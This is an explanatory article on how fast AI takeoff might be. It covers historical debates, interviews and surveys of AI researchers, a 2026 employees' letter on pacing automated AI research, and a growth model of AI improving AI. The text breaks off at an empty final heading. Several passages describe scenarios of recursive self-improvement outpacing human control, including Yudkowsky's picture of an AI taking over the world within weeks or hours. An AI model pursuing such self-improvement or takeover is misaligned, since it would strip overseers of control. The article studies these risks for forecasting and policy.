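# How Fast AI Insiders Expect AI Takeoff to Be, and What Their Views Assume

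## What takeoff means and how it can be fast or slow

AI takeoff is the period between the first AI that can do the work of human AI researchers and the first AI that is far beyond human ability in most fields. A fast takeoff would compress years of AI progress into months or less, while a gradual one would take many years or decades. A longer takeoff would give companies and governments more time to notice problems and respond to them.

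Most arguments for a fast takeoff start from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. If this speeds up AI progress dramatically, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Whether this could happen was once a question mainly for philosophers and bloggers, but it is now a practical one for the people who run AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies now aim to automate their own research, and that AI systems already write most of the code inside those companies.

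### Four questions that people often confuse

The timeline is the date when AI reaches a given level, here that of a human AI researcher. Many forecasters use a looser milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra observes in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder kind of AI in mind. Their takeoff looks longer because they measure it from an earlier point.

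Takeoff speed is the pace of progress after that date, and it depends on what one measures. Cotra prefers to measure physical technology, by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, instead measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. In 2023 he estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. His measure starts well before AI can replace a researcher, so the three years are not directly comparable with takeoff as defined above.

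A takeoff is continuous if AI abilities improve smoothly rather than in jumps. The French AI safety centre CeSIA's textbook separates continuity from speed, since a very fast takeoff can still be continuous. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though each point on it is only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

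Takeoffs can also differ in how far progress goes. AI research could accelerate for three months and then stall slightly above the level of the best human researchers, or a takeoff could last fifteen years and end with abilities that no human institution can match.

When takeoff starts doesn't determine how fast it will be. One imaginary researcher expects a late but fast takeoff. She believes that present methods lack an essential idea, which nobody will find before 2050. By then the world will have an enormous number of chips, so the first AI to use the idea can run on many of them at once and improve its own software, reaching superhuman ability within months. Her colleague expects an early but gradual takeoff. He thinks AI will match human AI researchers in 2028, but that every step beyond that will need larger data centres, new chip factories and long experiments, and he expects this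 to take twenty years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold some version of his view.

Forecasters think that when takeoff starts is correlated with how fast it goes, but they disagree about the direction. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote that many at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be fewer idle chips for better software to use. Cotra expects people who predict a slower takeoff to also predict a later start. Both can be right, because Altman's reason concerns the stock of hardware, whereas general difficulty in AI research would both delay takeoff and slow it down.

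### From Good's essay to Christiano's definition

The statistician Irving John Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

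Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, a prediction that Boys Who Cried AI, an online record of AI forecasts, lists as incorrect. The failure is evidence against his timeline but little evidence about speed, because nobody built the machine that was supposed to start the explosion. A larger gap in his argument is that it doesn't specify how quickly each machine would design the next. If each machine took twice as long to design as the one before, machines would keep improving without an explosion.

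Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued about the speed of takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as the mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, an AI redesigns itself in a rapid spiral and is able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that claims its tools improve one another so well that it will soon dominate most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools partly to build better tools, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought the team fell short because good tools need thousands of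 small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team makes one of its tools 50 percent better and that tool accounts for 5 percent of the team's performance, the team gains 2.5 percent, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the gain is 25 percent. Engelbart made editing easier but could not improve the parts of the brain that produce good arguments, whereas an AI might rewrite the software that does its thinking. Yudkowsky expected such a system to "either flatline or blow up", because only a narrow range of conditions would produce improvement at a pace people could follow. Hanson countered that economies are full of such loops (more people have more ideas, which help feed more people) and that none had let a single actor take over the world.

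They met again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry had. By Hanson's account on Overcoming Bias, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson gave the result little weight, saying that contrarians usually win such debates. The motion combined speed with the concentration of power, but a takeoff could be fast without leaving one project in charge.

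In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group guide to the book, explains his reasoning. The rate of improvement is the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system further. Bostrom expected effort to surge once AI reached human level, first because investors would rush in and later because the AI itself would do most of the work. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one. Grace was not persuaded. Bostrom had argued in part that a new human-level AI could make sudden gains by reading the internet or buying more hardware. One objection in the discussion below Grace's summary was that developers would have used up such easy gains before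 AI reached human level. The objection has held up well, at least for reading, because developers trained language models on much of the web long before those models could do research.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, redefined "slow" takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", proposing to judge takeoff by its effect on world output. Under his definition, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it does.

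Even a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would be very fast. At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, close to the recent average, world output takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. If world output doubled between 2030 and 2034, and doubled again during 2035, it would have grown fourfold in five years and the takeoff would still count as slow. On Bostrom's scale, the same takeoff would be moderate. So would one in which years of AI progress happened in several months, which most people now call fast.

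Christiano expected this path because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one and usually comes first. Somewhat weaker AI would therefore transform the economy before extremely powerful AI existed. He thought the best counterargument, which Yudkowsky had also used, was that the biological difference between chimpanzees and humans is fairly small, yet only humans build civilisations. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, while companies will tune every generation of AI for usefulness. This is a good answer as long as usefulness rises roughly in step with the abilities developers can measure, but that was the point in dispute.

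In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander says Christiano took over the gradualist side from Hanson but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time. World output is also an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, describes an economy in which AI improves steadily but remains a small part of the whole until just before it becomes dominant. The technology would then progress gradually, but growth figures would show almost nothing until late.

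The term "slow takeoff" has also misled people. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong writer Raemon admits to having long assumed that "slow" meant more calendar time, when people using the term mostly meant a smooth takeoff. Raemon suspects that a smooth takeoff would arrive sooner on average, because AI would be contributing to AI research all along, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

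### How the loop works, and why software comes first

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take on more and more research tasks and do them faster and better than people. This effectively enlarges the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it again. They estimate that if AI reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the companies now employ thousands. Once AI did all the research, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce a hundredfold over months or years, growth that took the population of researchers in the United States seven decades.

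Older technologies have loops too. For example, engineers use computers to design better computer chips. Those loops cover a small part of the work, and people do the rest at human speed. A loop that covers nearly all of the work would be new.

This loop can run faster through software than through hardware. If researchers find an algorithm that halves the computing power needed to run a model, their company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, almost as soon as engineers install the change. A better chip design doesn't help until factories make the chips and builders put up data centres to hold them, which usually takes years. A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether such an explosion is possible. In the gradual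 scenario that Cotra sketches, AI also helps to improve itself, but the loop is complete only after machines have automated physical work too, from chipmaking to construction.

Some critics doubt that AI systems can sustain their own improvement at all. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a sealed system of AI agents to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl. He argues that current models improve most at tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, and that choosing what to research is not one of them. The comparison fits a system that receives no outside correction. But as Chan and colleagues point out, an AI does receive some correction when it changes a training method and measures whether the resulting model is better. How much of AI research allows such measurements is an unsettled empirical question.

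### What the speed depends on

Any forecast of takeoff speed depends mostly on six assumptions. Chan and colleagues discuss the first five as factors that could slow the loop.

- New ideas get harder to find, so progress accelerates only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty.
- Researchers test ideas on chips, and a far larger workforce that shares the same compute may spend most of its time waiting for experiments.
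- Models need data to learn from, which they can generate and check for themselves in mathematics and coding much more easily than in biology.
- If a few research tasks resist automation, the people who still do them may set the pace for everything else.
- Some steps take time however able the researchers are, above all the training of a new model, which can last three months or more.
- Improvement has a ceiling somewhere, and a takeoff that meets it early will end before AI is far beyond human ability.

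The people best placed to judge these assumptions are mostly insiders, meaning current or former researchers and leaders at the frontier AI companies, and other researchers who work closely with company staff or data. Christiano is an insider because he used to be a researcher at OpenAI. Davidson is one because he works with company staff. His co-authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Hanson and Yudkowsky are outsiders by this definition, although insiders still use their arguments.

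Insiders see results that their companies never publish. Many also have money at stake. Salvaggio notes that a report of faster research at Anthropic appeared in the same month as the company's planned stock market listing, for which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But financial interest does not explain everything insiders say. Pachocki and Clark put their names to a paper that urges governments to consider outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, including their own employers.

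## What AI researchers say in interviews and surveys

Anonymous interviews remove some of the pressure that AI company leaders face when they talk about takeoff in public, where investors, regulators and job applicants are listening. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and identified them only by number and type of employer. Nearly all accepted that AI might one day improve itself, but they disagreed about what would slow that process and how sudden the change would be.

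### The 25 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. But 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 people must have both ranked the risk near the top and doubted that growth would be explosive. These views are compatible because the most common worry, which appears in 18 transcripts, was that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and a modest acceleration could do that too. Ranking the risk highly therefore doesn't imply expecting a fast takeoff. None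 of the 14 core questions was about how many months or years a takeoff would last.

The sample also leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Only about one in seven people invited agreed to talk. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. The interviewer asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027* before asking whether they expected an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within one year. The interviewer briefly described it to anyone unfamiliar with it, which may have influenced how they pictured takeoff.

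The analysis also has weaknesses. Field alone sorted the transcripts into themes, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Anthropic's model Claude helped classify the answers for the study's charts, which cover how seriously each person took the risk and how clear they thought the path to automation was. Counts such as 16 of 25 are best read as rough indications.

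Participants broadly agreed on the path to automated research. Seventeen described a progression in which AI tools first speed up researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports that 12 of the 21 people who gave a clear answer expected the scaling of current methods to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Many of the sceptics thought AI still lacked something that scaling would not supply, such as memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. According to Field, interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound.

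### A threshold, a ceiling or a gradual change

Participants 1, 3 and 6 were all research scientists at frontier companies, but they imagined the process quite differently.

In Participant 1's view, a model must be able to judge and rank its own answers before it can improve without help, and until fairly recently models could not do this. Once they can, Participant 1 argued, "one massive binding constraint, which is human time" disappears. Participant 1 suggested dating this change by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures by how long the tasks take people. Participant 1 assumed that this length doubles every four months and guessed that tasks of 40 hours were five doublings away, which would take 20 months, until roughly spring 2027.

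Participant 3 saw no definite limit to self-improvement except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Such a ceiling would limit how far a takeoff goes, but the takeoff could still start very fast.

Participant 6 thinks self-improvement is already under way and resembles a growing supply of labour. This researcher objected to the idea that it is absent today and will begin when somebody gets it working. Participant 6 disagrees with Participant 1 about whether there is a sharp starting point, though a smooth takeoff can still be fast.

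Participants raised compute as a limit in 11 interviews, more than any other limit, and data in five. Some saw the compute shortage as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought it might prevent explosive growth altogether.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce many. Participant 17, a PhD student, argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart, and a model trained on past research tends to learn what is typical.

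For an earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities. They said planning and forming hypotheses were vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took up much of their time, even for senior people. One participant estimated that AI able to carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect, would automate 60 percent of their working hours. If the remaining 40 percent still ran at human speed, that person's projects could go at most two and a half times faster. A larger speedup would require AI to take over some of the planning and judgement too.

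Owen's participants also made five-year predictions, which can now be partly tested. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions by about 2029. Two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four were in between. So far, the two optimists have been the most accurate about when engineering would be automated. In July 2026, less than two years after Owen published, Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that he no longer writes code and that Claude follows his high-level instructions to run experiments testing his ideas. Cloud is one researcher at a company that sells such tools, but as the previous section noted, AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. This evidence has less bearing on what happens after engineering is automated, when research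 taste may become the scarce skill.

### Estimates of how much faster

In March 2024 interviews published in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave numerical estimates of the acceleration. The interviewer asked them to imagine each person at their company replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's research labour by 900. In this scenario, the company's compute for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate, and the copies run on additional chips.

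The table shows how long each researcher thought various amounts of progress would take in this scenario, with the implied speed-up in brackets.

| Researcher | 3 years of normal progress | 10 years of normal progress | Other amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years (1.5×) | 4–5 years (2–2.5×) | 30 years' worth in 10 years (3×) |
| 2 | – | – | 5 years' worth in 18 months (3.3×) |
| 3 | – | – | 60 years' worth in 3 years (20×) |
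| 4 | under 4 months (10×) | 3–4 years (2.5–3.3×) | – |
| 5 | 1 year (3×) | 1–2 years (5–10×) | – |

Forethought summarises the answers as a 2- to 20-fold speedup in progress and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. Even a 20-fold speedup is small compared with the 900-fold increase in the workforce, which is nearly ten doublings. If every doubling helped equally, each would speed up progress by only 7 to 36 percent.

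Most of the researchers cited compute as a constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so extra researchers would mostly make the wait longer. Others thought that a vast AI workforce could use the same chips much better by removing subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and testing ideas on small models. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on people's ratings, which may not improve very small language models even though it works on larger ones.

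The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. By Researcher 4's figures, the first three years' worth of progress takes under four months, but the next seven years' worth takes about three years, perhaps because the easy gains run out. Researcher 5 expected progress to keep speeding up, with the first three years' worth taking a year and the next seven years' worth taking a year at most. Researcher 4's first few months would count as a fast takeoff if AI advanced far enough during them, but nothing in Researcher 1's answers would.

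The interviewer didn't ask what would happen as the AI workers improved beyond their initial human-level skill, which is the most important part of recursive self-improvement. This omission makes the estimates conservative. On the other hand, a company that automates its research would have to find chips to run its AI workers, and the scenario assumes these are provided. Forethought found the five interviewees through existing professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress. They also answered in 2024, before AI agents did much research work.

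### Larger surveys

The large surveys of AI experts cover far more people but fewer insiders. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early one, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, and experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. On that estimate, takeoff could easily take decades.

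Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers who had published at machine-learning conferences how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In the survey's version of the argument, technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it a 41–60 percent chance in all three rounds of the survey since 2016. Asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point and, in the two most recent rounds, a 60 percent chance within 30 years. Between 213 and 386 people answered each question in each round.

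The typical machine-learning author therefore did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. The answers hardly changed between 2016 and the latest round, even though AI changed greatly. Perhaps progress in AI is weak evidence about takeoff speed, or most respondents had no detailed view that new evidence could change.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields, including technical staff from frontier companies, who make regular forecasts about AI. In answers from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it by 2050. AGI here meant an affordable system that outperforms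 highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. On average, the experts gave an 11 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would rank with the rise of humans. That figure depends on when experts expect AGI as well as how fast they expect takeoff to be, because someone who expects AGI in 2050 would think this unlikely by 2040 even if they expected a fast takeoff afterward.

The panel has tended to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14 percent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent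 reliability by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. These errors are a reason to distrust the panel's later dates, including 2050. They are weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because people were still directing the research that produced these models.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

In the interviews by Field and colleagues, most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several named major obstacles. Some participants did not fit this pattern. Participant 13, a professor, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and Participant 6, who worked at a frontier company, expected gradual change.

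One explanation was closeness to the work. Participant 10, who used to work at a frontier company, said that people inside remember how weak the models were two years earlier and how many confident objections turned out to be false. The panel's underestimates fit this explanation, since most of its members work outside these companies. But company researchers have been surprised too. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote in July 2026 that the recent pace of progress had been a shock. General expertise doesn't seem to help much either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made in 2022 on 38 questions and found that experts in the relevant fields were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, people chosen for their forecasting record. Company researchers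 probably know better what AI can do now, but they still have to extrapolate to predict what it will do once people are no longer part of the loop.

Self-selection is another explanation. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to leave a university for an AI company, so some of the difference would exist before they saw any internal results. The four former company researchers provide a weak test. They have seen the work from inside but no longer depend on the employer, and their views of the path were mixed, as one would expect if closeness were only part of the cause. But four people is a very small sample, and people who leave a company may have been unusual to begin with. A better test would be to interview the same researchers before and after they join a company.

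More sceptical participants attributed these expectations to financial incentives. Frontier companies answer to investors and benefit when people believe that enormous progress is near. This explanation is weaker for the anonymous interviews, since Participant 3 could not raise the company's share price by talking to Field. Incentives could still have an effect, because a person with valuable shares and like-minded colleagues may sincerely come to believe what benefits them financially. But financial incentives do not easily explain why researchers at these companies told Field that their own work could be dangerous.

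Academics face their own pressures not to take fast takeoff seriously in public. Participant 18, a PhD student, said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and Participant 7 thought academics feared for their funding. Participant 13 described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. Fear of ridicule can explain why academics rarely discuss takeoff, but they have little reason to hide their views in a survey that publishes only totals. Machine-learning authors gave a takeoff within two years only a 10 percent chance in such surveys, so at least some of their doubt is sincere. Some may also come from inattention, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts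 of AI safety.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views tended to form two groups. One expected rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute, because the groups assume different things about how AI research works. If a company reported that AI now did 90 percent of its coding, for example, one group would conclude that research was close to full automation, while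 the other would reply that coding was never what held research back.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The public list had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it that day into *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Anthropic staff accounted for 533 and OpenAI staff for 330, together about three-quarters of the total. By 2 August the count had reached 1,324, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

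The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They were much more cautious about speed, writing that "it is hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress", in a text that Clark, one of the signatories, reprinted in a newsletter. They warned of a real risk that capabilities would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. A person who gives a fast takeoff a 10 percent chance could sign that warning, so signing it does not show that someone expects a fast takeoff.

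The letter is good evidence that over a thousand employees, including chief scientists at several companies, consider a dangerous acceleration plausible enough to prepare for. It can't be used to estimate what share of AI company staff expect one, because people who think the risk is negligible had little reason to sign, and some who expect a very fast takeoff may have refused because they distrust government control. The signatories also didn't all agree on the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a pause, and that Danny Sawyer of Google signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

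Seventy signatories added public comments, and the few who mentioned timing gave a wide range of estimates. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years. An anonymous Anthropic employee described an internal debate over whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or four. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI in three to ten years. These comments all give timelines, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, came closest to discussing takeoff speed. He wrote that the models do more of the work every month and have significantly increased the company's rate of progress, and that he is not sure "if or where it tops out".

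## A growth model of AI improving AI

Whether AI progress would keep speeding up once AI did the research depends on two opposing forces. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, but each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Most attempts to weigh these forces use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady through the twentieth century even though the number of researchers multiplied.

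### A small example

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, introduces the two forces with an example in which a fixed stock of chips can initially run one AI researcher. The AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

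If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the second lasts a month and a half and the third just over a month. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up in the second because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

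### The equation

Chan and colleagues write the general version as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β were 0, a team of fixed size could keep doubling software quality at the same pace forever. If β is 1, each doubling of quality halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

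The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, E grows with A, because software that costs half as much to run lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If an improvement instead halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can use the saving to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that this gain is also worth twice as many researchers, and call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

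growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The growth rate now rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The usual way to express this is the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Growth stays steady only if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which happens when software doubles r times for every doubling of research labour. Researchers can therefore estimate r before automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human workforce behind it has grown, though the estimates so far are very uncertain.

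### Nine doublings at three settings

The table shows how long software quality would take to double nine times, a 512-fold improvement, under each of three assumptions. In each case the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. The values in the first row come from Chan and colleagues, who averaged earlier estimates for three fields of AI research.

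| Case | λ | β | r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3.4 months | 0.5 months | about 17 months |
| Steady | equal to β | equal to λ | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | about 40 months |
| Slowing | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.5 months | 24 months | about 107 months |

In the accelerating case, λ − β is 0.39, so every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 24 percent less time than the one before. In the slowing case, each doubling takes about 23 percent more time than the one before.

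In the accelerating case, progress speeds up slowly at first. It averages a little more than twice today's pace over the whole 17 months, but the last three doublings, which would take over a year at today's pace, take about two months in total. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. The slowing case takes almost nine years, including two for the last doubling.

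The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents in the accelerating case were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the nine doublings would take about 25 months. A value of r just above 1 would change little. With λ only 0.05 above β, the nine doublings would take about 35 months, compared with 40 in the steady case.

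The λ of 1.40 in particular may be too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Forethought's five interviewees expected 900 times as much research labour to speed up progress 2- to 20-fold, which corresponds to a λ between 0.1 and 0.44, though they assumed that compute for experiments would grow no faster than usual. The historical estimates come from years when compute and the workforce grew together, so they may overstate the effect of adding researchers by including gains that came from more compute.

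### The jump when automation arrives

All three cases leave out a one-time jump in research labour. They start at the pace that a few thousand human researchers at each leading company sustain today. If AI replaced those researchers, the workforce would become far larger almost at once, and progress would speed up before the feedback loop had completed its first cycle.

The jump would be large because training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained a frontier model can then run a very large number of copies. Forethought roughly estimates that the extra labour might cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two.

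A faster start shortens every case in the table by the same proportion. If the first doubling took one month, nine doublings would take about 4 months in the accelerating case, 9 in the steady case and 24 in the slowing case. So even with r at 0.7, a large enough jump would fit more than three years of progress at today's pace into two years.

Forethought works through a more extreme version, in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. In that version, AI makes about five years of progress at today's rate in the first year, about a year and a half in the second and about one year in the third. Someone who expects diminishing returns to eventually slow progress could therefore still expect a dramatic first year.

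The jump may be less sudden than this suggests. The first AI able to do all AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, until better software made them more efficient. Some of the speed-up should also come before takeoff as defined here begins. Once AI does 95 percent of the tasks, human researchers can spend all their time on the remaining 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much human effort. This would make takeoff start sooner and leave a smaller jump for later.

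A value of λ that fits modest growth in a human workforce may be badly wrong for a sudden thousandfold increase. If λ were 0.7 at every scale, a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 126 times as fast, whereas Forethought guesses three to six times as fast.

### More copies or better researchers

The step from A to E treats two different kinds of improvement as interchangeable. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of the same AI, while more capable software gives it better researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper models the two kinds separately, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do and efficiency as how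 much research a unit of compute yields on those tasks.

This correction can raise or lower the predicted acceleration. If large numbers of AI researchers can't make up for a lack of talent, efficiency gains are worth less than the model assumes, and progress would accelerate less or not at all. But capability gains would be worth more, since a single brilliant AI researcher might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason the true r could be higher than existing estimates.

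In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably choose the better mix. That seems right if the efficiency model is realistic, but the remaining corrections suggest that the model is too optimistic.

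### How much research can run at once

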